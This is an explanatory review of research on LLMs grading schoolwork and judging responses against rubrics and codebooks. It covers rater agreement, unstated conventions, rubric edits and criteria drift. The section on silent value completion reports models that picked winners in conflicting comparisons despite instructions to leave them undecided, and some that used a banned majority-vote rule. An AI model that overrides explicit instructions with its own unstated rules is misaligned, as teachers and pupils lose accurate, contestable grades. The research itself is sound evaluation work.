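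Older results on codebooks are mixed. Halterman and Keith removed parts of a codebook one at a time and found that Mistral-7B did best with the full codebook, though they warn against generalising from one model and one codebook. In *Exploring the Human-LLM Synergy in Advancing Theory-driven Qualitative Analysis* (2024), adding examples or extra reasoning to a codebook that people had written barely changed the model's agreement with them.

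### Is what is hard for raters also hard for the model?

Cohn and colleagues (2024) noticed that GPT-4 struggled with the question on which the raters had struggled most, and suggested that rater agreement might give a rough forecast of a model's performance. If so, a team could tell after one calibration round which questions are worth automating. The two later Vanderbilt studies allow a rough check:

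| Agreement | Between raters, before discussion | Model with plain prompt | Model with final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoTAL*, Rules Task | 0.86 | 0.930 | 0.968 |
| *CoTAL*, Engineering Task | 0.84 | 0.970 | 0.965 |
| *CoTAL*, Debugging Task | 0.74 | 0.561 | 0.779 |
| Inquizzitor, Debugging Task | 0.94 | 0.923 | 0.961 |
| Inquizzitor, Engineering Task | 0.91 | 0.897 | 0.906 |
| Inquizzitor, Rules Task | 0.87 | 0.913 | 0.960 |

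Rater agreement on a question did not consistently predict how well the model scored it. The raters' figures for *CoTAL* are ordinary kappas and the rest are weighted kappas, so only the order of the tasks within each study can be compared. In *CoTAL*, the Debugging Task was clearly the hardest for both the raters and the model. In the Inquizzitor study, the raters agreed least on the Rules Task, but GPT-4o scored it almost as well as the easiest task.

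*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared the models' labels with one student's, both on texts where two other students agreed and on texts where they didn't. On the seven tasks with better human agreement, the models matched that student on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed and 66% when they didn't. Guessing would match about half, since each text had only two possible labels. The models also disagreed with each other far more on the texts that divided the students.

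The Zurich patients show the same pattern. The three clinicians agreed perfectly on the healthiest group and less well on the most seriously ill, and GPT-OSS-120B with guidelines had 98% exact matches in the first group and 56% in the second. But healthy patients have few illnesses to add up, so they are easier for anyone to score. Some lists for the sicker patients also left out necessary facts, such as the stage of a kidney disease. A guideline can't supply those facts, but it can specify what the grader should do when they are missing.

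Habibullah and colleagues further trained five open models on thousands of human-graded answers. After this training, the models' errors were larger for students on whom the two human graders disagreed, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.48. Before the training, there was no consistent relationship. The models were then often far too harsh or too generous overall, which affects easy and hard answers alike. If a grader is still wrong about ordinary answers, the raters' disagreements probably won't show where it will make mistakes.

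Coder agreement is harder to predict for categories than for texts. *Conduct Under Pressure* ranked 17 categories by how well coders agreed on them, and the models' ranking correlated at 0.29 with the average ranking of three people. The people's rankings didn't match each other much better, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.65.

On the Engineering Task, GPT-4 departed from the raters' decisions on two issues, both of which the raters had argued about. A team therefore has reason to test extra answers on the issues its raters disputed, even after writing guidelines for them. But no one could have predicted from the raters' disagreements that GPT-4 would add up nine points wrongly, or that it would fail to treat "run off" and "runoff" as the same, as it did in 2024. To find such mistakes, someone also has to check the scores that no human would dispute.

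## What happens when guidelines leave something unsaid?

An LLM grader has to return a score even when its guidelines don't cover the answer it is grading, so it applies a rule of its own. If that rule differs from the raters', the error looks just like a failure to follow the guidelines, even though the model didn't violate any of them.

Gaps arise partly because people settle things in conversation. In *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis*, Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers often clarify definitions with each other while they write or use a codebook, and that these informal decisions don't always make it into the final version. Codebook writers also assume some prior knowledge when they choose how much detail to include. Someone writing for science teachers, for instance, wouldn't explain what a fair test is.

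Raters can also follow a rule without noticing it. Suppose a pupil writes, "Yes. Actually no, because it rained more in the second test." Both raters take the second sentence as the pupil's real answer and give 3 points. Because they never disagree, they don't discuss the rule in the calibration round, and nobody writes it down. A model given a guideline that "yes" always scores 0 might well give this answer 0. A rule that raters apply consistently but that appears nowhere in the rubric or guidelines is an unstated convention.

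Gaps in written guidelines affect newcomers most. Tai and Li (2026) show this in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, using a codebook for statements about European Union summits. Coders decide whether each statement claims credit, shares credit, shifts blame or is only descriptive. After several rounds of training, the original team reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43.

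The newcomers may also have been less skilled or less careful, so missing text may not explain the whole difference. Written materials alone can work much better than they did here. The outsiders whom Ariel and Laban recruited also had only written materials, yet they agreed closely with the authors.

### One piece of evidence, two points

The clearest case in grading is the 2024 question about errors in the rainfall diagram. Pupils could earn one point for identifying each of the two errors and another for explaining it scientifically. Cohn and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to cite the same evidence for more than one point, which the human raters didn't accept. The researchers hadn't mentioned this in the first prompt or in the reasoning attached to its examples, and GPT-4 gave too many points.

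Suppose a pupil writes, "The absorption arrow is too big," and earns a point for identifying an error. A grader could then cite the same words as evidence of scientific reasoning, because "too big" loosely implies that the ground can't soak up more water than has fallen. Each criterion looks satisfied when read alone. The raters' rule is about how the two criteria relate, so it is easy to leave out of a rubric that lists each point separately.

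> **Guideline (illustration).** Do not award two points for the same words. If a pupil identifies an error but does not explain it, award only the point for identifying it. One sentence can earn both points if one part identifies the error and another part explains it.

Without its last sentence, this guideline would be too strict on a pupil who writes, "The absorption arrow is too big because more water can't soak in than fell."

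During error correction, the researchers addressed GPT-4's reuse of evidence and report that this largely solved the problem, although GPT-4 still used the same evidence twice in a few answers. QWK rose from 0.65 to 0.83 on identifying the wrong arrow size and from 0.64 to 1.00 on explaining it. But the researchers corrected other faults at the same time. GPT-4 had also scored the explanations perfectly when the prompt's examples included no reasoning, so some of the gain only reversed the harm caused by adding reasoning.

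It isn't clear from the study whether the raters had discussed reuse or had simply never allowed it. If they had discussed it, a log of their rulings would have revealed the omission before GPT-4 scored anything. Otherwise, they could easily have been unaware of their own rule until a grader broke it.

### When the rubric doesn't determine the result

Sometimes a rubric doesn't determine a winner, but an LLM judge picks one anyway without stating the extra assumption behind its choice. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this silent value completion in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*.

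In one example, two responses answer the question "How can I get to campus?" Response A describes walking and taking the bus, and mentions the cost. Response B briefly recommends one option.

| Criterion | Response A | Response B | One set of weights | Another set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
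| Uses at most 12 words | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The difference between the two responses is:

D = Σ w(k) x(k)

Here, w(k) is the weight of criterion k, and x(k) is 1 if A does better on it, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The rubric permits both sets of weights, but A wins with the left-hand weights, which give 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.40, and B wins with the right-hand weights, which give −0.40. Pan and colleagues count a verdict as supported only if D has the same sign under every set of weights that the rubric permits.

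School rubrics avoid some of these conflicts by adding up points. On the Rules Task, all nine points count equally, so the researchers have already decided how a pupil's strengths and weaknesses trade off. But a rubric can still leave unclear how to score an answer that contains both a correct and an incorrect statement. If it only awards a point for the correct statement, the grader has to decide whether the incorrect one cancels that point. That decision then applies to the whole class, and the teacher may never learn that the grader made it.

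Pan and colleagues built a test called TradeoffBench to measure how often models make such choices. It contains 4,200 pairs of responses to simple tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion, where a program can check five criteria exactly: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In 2,566 pairs, one response is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In 289, the two are equal on all five. In the other 1,345, each response is better than the other on at least one criterion.

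The researchers first gave six open models only a list of which response had won each criterion. They told the models to leave conflicts between criteria undecided and not to use weights, priorities or majority votes. All six models got every clear winner and every tie right, but they also picked winners in conflicts. The rate ranged from 9% of conflicts for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

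The prompt did contain a rule, so this part of the test measures whether models disobey a rule more than what they do without one. It still shows something about what models do by default. When the researchers swapped the labels on the two responses, many of the models' picks changed with the order. In the 577 cases where the models chose the same response both times, they always chose the one that had won more criteria, even though the prompt had banned deciding by majority vote.

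Models that reason before answering did far better. Three such models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a rule that nobody has written, as a separate test of OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol shows. It judged the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders:

| GPT-6.1-sol, 400 judgments of conflicting pairs | Told to leave conflicts undecided | No rule about conflicts |
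|---|---|---|
| Picked a winner | 0 | 176 |
| Picked a winner without stating the assumption behind the choice | 0 | 119 |

GPT-6.1-sol's marks on the separate criteria showed the conflict in all 176 cases. The answer format may partly explain why the model left assumptions unstated, since 52 answers contained only the marks and a verdict. On other material, where the researchers left room for explanations, the model picked a winner in 36 conflicts and stated its assumption in 29. A teacher who asks only for a score should therefore expect more unstated assumptions than one who asks for reasons.

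### Conventions hidden in the human scores

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for rules that human raters had followed but the criteria didn't contain. They compared three inexpensive LLM judges with two "decision models", which choose among permitted answers without writing text. All five read the same criteria, without examples. They judged material from seven public collections with human scores, including essays, chatbot conversations and answers to factual questions.

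The largest gap was on essays by learners of English in grades 8 to 12. The grammar criteria have five levels, based on whether errors occur "throughout" or are "many", "some", "minimal" or "few or no", but do not define how many errors count as "many". The two human raters gave the same grammar level to 50.4% of essays. The LLM judges and one of the decision models, Jev, matched the human score on between 0.4% and 19.0% of essays, and on average placed essays one to two levels too low. Both raters put one essay at level 2, while the models put it at level 1 and Google's Gemini found errors in nearly every clause.

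Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters had learned in training what to expect from pupils who are still learning English. The models had only the written criteria, which described the top level as "native-like facility". The models came much closer to the human scores on cohesion, where the criteria name visible features such as transitional words. They matched 36% to 45% of those scores, about as often as the raters matched each other.

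The researchers found signs of other unstated conventions:

| What the models had to judge | Criterion in their text | What the human scores seem to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a chat reply is interesting | The top level is for a reply that is very interesting or presents an interesting fact | Interest compared with the other replies in the same collection |
| Whether a reply uses a supplied fact | The reply uses the fact well | A reply passes if there was no fact to use |
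| Whether a reply is understandable | Ignore whether it is otherwise well formed | A reply that contradicts itself fails |
| Whether an answer is factually correct | The top level is for entirely accurate answers | Some answers with a factual error still reach the top level |

A team shouldn't automatically add such conventions to its guidelines. Two of three raters gave the top level for accuracy to an answer that claimed an SD card needs no power supply. The models marked it down, which fits the criterion, so the human score needs correcting. But a ruling on what "some errors" means for learners probably does belong in the guidelines.

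A missing convention can shift every score in the same direction, and some common checks won't detect this. When the researchers raised every essay score from Jev and the LLM judges by one level, 47% to 60% of the scores matched the human ones, up from 13% to 30%. Jev had already ranked the essays about as well as a single human rater does, so a correlation with the human scores would not have revealed the problem.

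Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem either. In the five collections scored mainly on graded levels rather than pass or fail, the models agreed with each other more than with the human raters. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Studying where several models disagree is a good way to find ambiguous wording, but it can miss a convention that none of them was given.

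Rao and Callison-Burch call their account exploratory. They inferred the conventions from the errors, and no experiment tested whether adding the missing text improved the scores. The models might just tend to avoid top marks. Results from Perplexity's Decider, the other decision model, also complicate the account. When the question was posed one way, Decider matched 51.0% of all the essay scores, close to the raters' own 51.4%, although it had the same criteria and no examples. Nothing published about its training explains this, but the criteria may have been enough because the model had learned elsewhere how people use such scales.

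### Is the fault in the model, the text or the scores?

A missing rule and a rule the model doesn't follow both lower agreement, so a team has to read the errors to tell them apart. In the audit Tai and Li propose, the team runs a model on texts that people have already labelled and finds the categories with unusually poor or lopsided results. For each main pattern of errors, the team reads five to ten of the texts alongside the codebook, the human label and the model's label, then sorts the errors by source. The examples in this table apply Tai and Li's scheme to the Engineering Task.

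| Source | How to recognise it | Example (illustration) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | The written rule clearly supports the human score | 3 points for suggesting "other amounts of rainfall", against a guideline | Improve the prompt or change the model |
| Doubtful human score | The rule supports the model, or people scored similar answers differently | Two almost identical vague answers score 1 and 2 | Review the human scores |
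| Codebook defect | The text is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, but its intended meaning is clear enough to repair | The rubric leaves open whether a pupil must name a constraint | Clarify the text |
| New rule needed | The existing definition doesn't determine the result | "Yes, if she does it again with the same rain" | Ask the raters to decide |

Tai and Li rewrite the codebook only to fix defects, and only when the same problem appears in most of the texts they read. In the codebook for political violence in Pakistan, the definition of an assassination required deliberate targeting, but a clarification applied the label to any case where a body turned up with bullet wounds or signs of torture. Llama 3.3 often labelled killings as assassinations when the human coders had chosen "other", a category that the codebook defined mainly by what it excluded.

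The researchers added the targeting condition to the clarification and gave "other" positive criteria. On 1,045 new documents, F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. Although the researchers had not edited the entry for riots, its F1 also rose, from 0.73 to 0.77. Perhaps the edits made the model less likely to put riots under "other".

The researchers did not change the codebook entry for government attacks on civilians, even though Llama found only 46% of such cases in the first set of documents. The problem was the human labels, which differed between nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses. Repeatedly rewording the codebook to match those labels would only fit it to inconsistent labeling.

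The codebook for European summits contained a contradiction. One clarification put statements that Europe "must" or "should" act under "descriptive", while other guidance allowed a speaker to give credit for future actions. The researchers decided that such statements are descriptive only if they credit nobody in particular. F1 for shared credit then rose from 0.59 to 0.65 on new statements, and F1 for "descriptive" fell slightly. Tai and Li acknowledge that a higher F1 shows the model reproduces the human labels better but doesn't prove that the new wording is right.

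Whether a gap in the guidelines is a defect or calls for a new rule can depend on who classifies it. An outsider reading the 2024 rubric would probably say that reused evidence needed a new rule, but the raters already had one, so to them the rubric had omitted it. The auditor should ask the original raters how they scored answers that reused evidence before treating the question as open.

### Explaining a score to the pupil

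Suppose the pupil who wrote "The absorption arrow is too big" asks why the answer earned one point instead of two. If the ruling on reused evidence is in the guidelines, the teacher can show it to the pupil, who can argue about whether it applies. If only the raters know it, the teacher can describe what they do but has no published rule to show. If the model used its own rule, the teacher may not know what it is.

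Sadler's *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) describes the same difficulty for university teachers. A teacher reading an essay sometimes realises that something outside the published criteria is crucial to its quality. But publishing a fixed list implies a promise that nothing else will count. The teacher can either disclose the extra criterion and admit that the list was inadequate, or keep quiet and leave the student with a misleading explanation of the grade.

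An LLM grader can make this worse because it will usually explain its score fluently in the rubric's own terms. If the pupil is told that the answer "lacks scientific reasoning" when the dispute is actually over whether the same words can count twice, an appeal against that explanation would address the wrong question.

### Can raters write down all of their judgment?

Sadler doubts that better lists of criteria can solve the problem. He distinguishes unclear criteria, which more information can fix, from indeterminacy, where even clearly written criteria and a clear rule for combining them can't produce the right grade. A teacher may find an essay brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on each. Published lists for written work usually contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such lists, and even those were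 incomplete. Any usable list will therefore omit something that matters for some essays.

He also reports that teachers adjust their marks on individual criteria until the total matches their overall impression. If the raters whose scores are used to test a model do the same, a low score for "organisation" may have little to do with organisation, and no description of organisation will then help the model reproduce it.

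Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, and his argument concerns complex, open-ended work such as essays, designs and performances. He excludes tasks whose criteria cover everything that matters about quality. The question about Morgan's two tests is much closer to the tasks he excludes, since it has one correct answer and one main reason. His argument therefore applies more strongly to a personal essay than to two sentences about rainfall.

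In *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test* (Lumley, 2002), four experienced raters thought aloud while scoring 24 short texts from an English test for people seeking to settle in Australia. They went through similar stages and tried to stay close to the scale, but its rules did "not cover all eventualities". Their first, intuitive impression of a text also influenced them heavily, and how they reconciled that impression with the scale was somewhat indeterminate. Lumley had chosen texts that had received surprising scores, so ordinary ones would probably have caused less trouble.

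In Lumley's study, the scale didn't fully determine the scores, but Lumley concludes that raters can still score consistently if they have adequate training and additional guidelines for difficult cases. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.71 to 0.91.

The practical reply to Sadler is that written guidelines can help a team even when they are incomplete. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge in Education*, accept that LLM graders have a limited ability to capture teachers' tacit judgment, the expertise that teachers use but can't fully put into words. Their grading system, for students preparing for the main school-leaving exam in New South Wales, therefore draws on official documents. One is a glossary of the verbs used in exam questions, which requires an answer to an "explain" question to connect causes with effects. Experienced markers may take this requirement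 for granted, but a model can apply it only if it has learned it or is given the text.

In a preliminary evaluation, the system's marks were comparable to human tutors', and its explanations were easier to trace to official standards. However, official documents contain only what an authority has chosen to publish, so they won't include what two raters agreed last week about unnamed constraints.

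An experiment by Pan and colleagues, which involved no LLM judge, suggests that the hardest part to write down is how to judge responses on each criterion. People had compared pairs of chatbot responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and had also chosen an overall winner. The researchers applied a fixed rule that a response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Using a person's own ratings, the rule contradicted that person's overall choice in only 16 of 2,707 cases, but it did so in 780 when the researchers substituted the average ratings of three other people.

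The rule for combining the ratings was fully explicit both times, but the way people judged each criterion changed. Guidelines are therefore likely to work best for matters such as exceptions, priorities and whether evidence can count twice, and worst for deciding whether a particular response is helpful. A sentence or two can settle a large share of raters' disputes about middle-school science answers. For essays, scored examples may have to convey more of what the raters agreed on, and some of it will remain known only to them.

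### Finding the gaps and handling them

The best way to find unstated conventions is to ask a fresh rater, who took no part in the discussions, to score answers from the rubric, guidelines and examples alone. Rao and Callison-Burch propose a similar test with untrained readers to find out whether their criteria lacked something or the models shared a bias. Comparing the fresh rater's scores with the original raters' and the model's helps to locate the fault:

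| Fresh rater's score | LLM grader's score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the original raters' | Same as the fresh rater's | The text omits a convention |
| Same as the original raters' | Differs | The model made an error, or lacks background that the fresh rater has |
| Differs from the original raters' | Differs from both | The text allows several readings |

The sample should include answers on which the original raters agreed easily, because their disputes won't reveal a convention they all followed without noticing. The fresh rater should also mark every place where they had to guess. Another science teacher from the same school may guess correctly and hide the gap, so someone with a different background is a stricter test. Once the team has explained the missing rule to a fresh rater, it needs someone else to test the revised text.

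Even careful testing won't reveal every gap, so the grader needs a permitted way to decline:

> **Instruction (illustration).** If the rubric and guidelines support two different scores, do not choose between them. Return "not covered", both scores, and one sentence on what the guidelines would have to specify.

On TradeoffBench, GPT-6.1-sol left all 400 conflicts undecided when the prompt told it to. It did worse with the same instruction on pairs of real chatbot responses where four people agreed that the criteria conflicted, picking a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. In those 16 judgments, its own marks on the criteria showed no conflict, so it had nothing to flag. The LLM judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study could also answer "cannot assess", but on 18 replies for which there was no fact to use, each judge marked 12 or 13 as failing to use the fact.

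So a team shouldn't rely entirely on the model to notice a gap. Pan and colleagues recommend having the model score each criterion and leaving the final decision to an ordinary program that applies the declared rule. A team could extend this to reused evidence by having the grader quote the words that earned each point and using a short program to flag every answer in which two points depend on the same words.

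Flagged answers should go to a person. Pan and colleagues have some evidence that this is a good use of that person's time. They took human ratings of chatbot conversations and picked winners by weighting four criteria equally. About 8% of these picks could change if each weight varied between 20% and 40%. That 8% included 54% of the picks that contradicted the rater's own overall choice.

A teacher who scores a referred answer also has to record the reason for the score. Otherwise the grader will refer the next similar answer too, and by then the teacher may have forgotten the first one and score it differently.

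## How detailed should guidelines be, and when must they be revised?

If a teacher adds a ruling every time the grader refers an answer to them, the guidelines will keep growing. This does no harm as long as each addition changes only the scores it is meant to change, but a ruling written for one kind of answer can also affect the scores of other kinds. People's own standards can also shift while they score.

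### When extra detail makes scoring worse

Very detailed reasoning in the 2024 Vanderbilt prompts led GPT-4 to reward the word "because". Cohn and colleagues found the same problem with the phrase "arrow size", which GPT-4 credited even when pupils hadn't connected it to the science. A likely cause is that a long explanation mentions many features of an answer without making clear which one decided the score.

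The attempt to stop GPT-4 rewarding praise for the faulty absorption arrow, which made it misjudge other answers, shows how narrow a correction sometimes has to be. The same question gave credit for some very similar answers. The first two answers here are invented, and the third is close to a real one:

| Answer | What it praises | Earns a point? |
|---|---|---|
| "It shows some of the water soaking in." | Where the water goes | Yes |
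| "It uses bigger arrows for more water." | The use of size to show amounts | Yes |
| "The arrow shows the amount of absorption." | The size of an arrow that is wrong | No |

A model that took the correction to mean "no credit for praising absorption" would now grade the first answer incorrectly. The study doesn't list the answers that were newly misgraded, so this is only one possible explanation. The test results for the arrow-size point don't reveal these new errors, because accuracy there rose from 91% to 94% after error correction, or about two more pupils graded correctly.

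The decision to rewrite the question still seems right, because a pupil who named the faulty arrow might have understood how arrows show amounts and missed the mistake. Even if a guideline specified the score for that answer, graders still couldn't tell from it what the pupil understood.

During error correction in 2024, the researchers put every clarification into examples and did not change the rubric. For the question about what the arrow sizes meant, the prompt grew from four examples to twelve. GPT-4 had scored every test answer correctly with four examples and no reasoning, but it got one wrong with twelve examples and reasoning. A difference of one answer proves little, but the extra work did not improve scoring on this question. This supports the later choice in *CoTAL* to add at most one corrective example per task.

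Long prompts also give a model more details to confuse. The prompt for the Debugging Task contained the rubric, a text version of the faulty code and an explanation of how pupils referred to their earlier rules. One pupil wrote that "in the third rule, it should be rainfall instead of the absorption". Cohn and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly identified the third rule as the "greater than" condition, but then matched it to a line of code from the "less than" condition and awarded a point for the wrong error.

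Studies disagree about how much detail a rubric needs. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) had four models score essays by learners of English with a full rubric, a simplified one or none. Three of the models scored about as accurately with the simplified rubric as with the full one, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with more detail. By contrast, *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), which used 1,200 answers, reports that a structured rubric improved every model's agreement with human graders.

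These results fit the pattern with IELTS, where the model seemed to have learned the criteria already. Training data probably includes plenty of advice on other essays too, but it can't include how one examiner divides the marks for a particular command. A paragraph on what counts as a clear explanation may therefore not be worth including in the prompt.

A few worked examples can be enough to make an LLM grader more accurate. When Habibullah and colleagues added two for each programming question, the average error of an open model, Qwen3-Coder, fell from 4.50 to 3.34 points out of 35. Gemini Flash-Lite's fell only from 3.34 to 3.03. The scores in those examples came from another model, so human-scored examples might work better. A grader can also hold students too closely to any sample answer in the prompt. Another open model in the study often took marks off for harmless differences from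 the reference solution, such as different variable names.

The choice of example essays also affects scores. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the model was shown past essays similar to each new one, very good or very bad examples pulled the new essay's score towards their own. A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay worked better.

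### Which edits raise agreement?

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of rubric edit, with GPT-4o and an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, as graders. They used school essays on three topics, which people had scored overall and on separate qualities such as organisation and word choice. They also used 250 chatbot responses to detailed instructions. Experts had rated each response overall and checked it against a list of yes-or-no questions. All the human scores came from the original rubrics, and the researchers edited only the rubrics given to the models.

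They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares the scores in pairs. Tau is 1 if the model and the people put every pair in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. These are some of the larger effects, with one case where an edit backfired:

| Edit | Material and model | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about each criterion in a separate prompt | Chatbot responses, GPT-4o | 0.167 → 0.464 |
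| Then add background and three examples | Word choice in persuasive essays, GPT-4o | 0.452 → 0.554 |
| The same addition | Word choice in persuasive essays, Llama | 0.547 → 0.507 |
| Cut 10–18 examples to three | Persuasive essays, general rubric, GPT-4o | 0.437 → 0.387 |
| The same cut | Essays about a set text, task-specific rubric, GPT-4o | 0.629 → 0.644 |
| Combine separate scores by a cautious rule instead of asking for an overall score | Persuasive essays, GPT-4o | 0.437 → 0.279 |

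The first five differences are statistically significant, and the researchers didn't test the last one for significance. The first edit reduces the influence of one judgment on the next. When the models answered all the yes-or-no questions together, their answers were heavily skewed towards "yes". Separate prompts for the nine points of the Rules Task would be easy to try, though they would cost more.

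Adding background and three representative examples, with high, middling and low scores, raised GPT-4o's agreement on every quality of every essay topic. Llama's agreement rose on some qualities, but on the persuasive essays it was significantly lower on three of the five than with separate prompts alone. Using fewer examples also had mixed effects. It helped both models on the one topic whose rubric, like the Engineering Task's, was written for a specific question. But the examples for that topic had no explanations, so the removed text may simply have been less useful.

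The cautious rule ranks one essay above another only if the first is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. A single disagreement about word choice can therefore prevent the rule from ranking two essays. Part of the drop to 0.279 must have another cause, because the overall rubric excluded spelling and grammar while the separate scores included them.

Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics lower agreement. Their evidence is that GPT-4o did relatively badly with the most complicated overall rubric, the one for persuasive essays. But that topic also differed from the others in the task and the pupils' age, so the rubric's complexity may not be the cause.

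Agreement among the human raters mattered more than any of these edits. On the overall ratings of chatbot responses, GPT-4o's tau was 0.79 when all three experts had given the same rating and 0.22 when all three differed. Adding three examples raised these figures only to 0.80 and 0.27. The disputed responses were probably harder to judge, so better scoring decisions wouldn't close the whole gap. Still, a team with a few extra hours would probably gain more from another calibration round with its raters than from a longer prompt.

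Tau, like a correlation, doesn't show whether a model is consistently too harsh, so a team that tries these edits should also check the actual scores.

### Criteria drift

A guideline that works as intended can still stop matching what the raters want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners use a tool for building automatic checks of a language model's output. The model had to pick out named entities, such as companies, from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade its outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift.

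Participants added criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One admitted to marking outputs as bad just to stay consistent with previous grades.

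The Vanderbilt raters also had to settle issues that their rubric left open, even though two trained raters with a rubric are not much like nine people grading a model's output for a short session, and a question with one correct answer leaves less room for drift. They could settle only the issues they had noticed. If a problem affects five of the 161 answers to the Engineering Task, a random sample of 32 has about a one-in-three chance of including none of them. If it affects ten, the chance is still about one in ten. Guidelines written after a 20% sample are therefore a first version, even if the raters' kappa is excellent.

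A single rater scored the remaining 129 answers. If that rater gave a vague answer a 2 early on, then grew stricter and gave a similar one a 1 an hour later, no one else would notice. To check for this, the rater can rescore 20 of the earliest answers at the end without looking at the first scores. If the new scores are mostly lower or mostly higher, the rater's standard has probably changed.

A rater who wants to change a rule partway through a class must either rescore the earlier answers or keep the old rule until the next class. The human scores used to test the LLM grader have to follow the new rule too, or the grader's correct uses of it will count as errors.

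Shankar and colleagues doubt that grading criteria ever fully settle, and compare grading to the work of courts, which keep facing new cases. For a short science question, the criteria should at least drift more slowly once the raters have read a few classes' answers. The drift could pick up again if the teaching changes and pupils start making different mistakes.

### Is a changed criterion an improvement?

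When people's criteria drift, they may just be adapting their standards to what they happened to see, rather than learning. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write two sets of criteria for a chatbot's answers, one after reading only the question and another after reading the chatbot's answer.

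Some of the later criteria look like improvements. After a chatbot recommended potentially harmful diets, one expert added that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. Other criteria just described the answer the expert was reading. When an answer opened by stating that a cereal was a poor choice, an expert added a criterion that answers should state this right away.

Before seeing an answer, the nutrition experts wrote no criteria about how easy it should be to understand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The experts may have felt no need to repeat themselves, or the answer in front of them may have narrowed their attention. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that such changes may be overfitting to the outputs, but they couldn't tell, because they didn't test which set of criteria led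 to more reliable scores. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any output, then review them against real outputs.

One expert answer can distort criteria in the same way. *Rubricon* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model compared responses with an expert's answer and turned the flaws it found into new criteria. The new criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, which risked penalising other correct answers.

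For schoolwork, a useful check is whether the raters could defend a change to a colleague who hasn't read the answer that prompted it. Accepting "accessible squares" as a reference to a constraint passes, because accessibility is one of the schoolyard's requirements. Giving 3 points for any mention of rainfall because so few pupils noticed the difference between the tests would fail, since it would only lower the standard to suit the class. Raters can also independently score some new answers under both the old and new wording. If they agree more under the new wording and still think its scores are fair, the change is probably an improvement.

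### Do guidelines carry over to other models and schools?

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. They used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and built 27 prompts by combining three options for each of three parts:

| Part of the prompt | Options |
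|---|---|
| Criteria | None; short grade boundaries; the university's full rubric |
| Expected marks | None; the usual spread of marks; the spread plus a warning against bunching marks in the middle |
| Method | Mark directly; mark criterion by criterion; choose a degree class, then a mark within it |

They tried every prompt on 153 assignments, chose the best one for each model, and tested it on the other 608. Each model had a different best prompt. Claude's and Gemini's contained no rubric, and GPT's contained only the grade boundaries. Including the full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks out of 100 and made almost no difference to the other two. Telling the models the usual spread of marks reduced Claude's and Gemini's average error by about half a mark, but the warning against bunching helped none of the models and made Claude slightly worse.

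A prompt's ranking at one university was almost useless for predicting its ranking at another, with correlations from −0.61 to 0.53. Gemini's best prompt at Cambridge included the full rubric. But these rankings are based on only 27 assignments from Cambridge and 32 from Nottingham, so much of the variation could be due to chance.

The final test gives firmer evidence that results don't carry over from one university to another. The highest quadratic weighted kappa by any method was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. Part of the difference arose because all three models pulled marks towards about 60. They marked work about 12 marks too high when people had given it less than 50, and marked first-class work about 12 too low. The models therefore do better at a university where many marks are near the middle. But the researchers calculated that this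 explained only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. The models were also less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan on work of similar quality.

Corsi and colleagues conclude that a university needs evidence from its own assignments and must collect it again whenever the model changes. That seems right for a grading prompt as a whole. But their rubrics were general criteria for degree work, and the prompts contained no scored examples or rulings on disputed answers, so the study doesn't show whether a specific ruling that works with one model will work with another.

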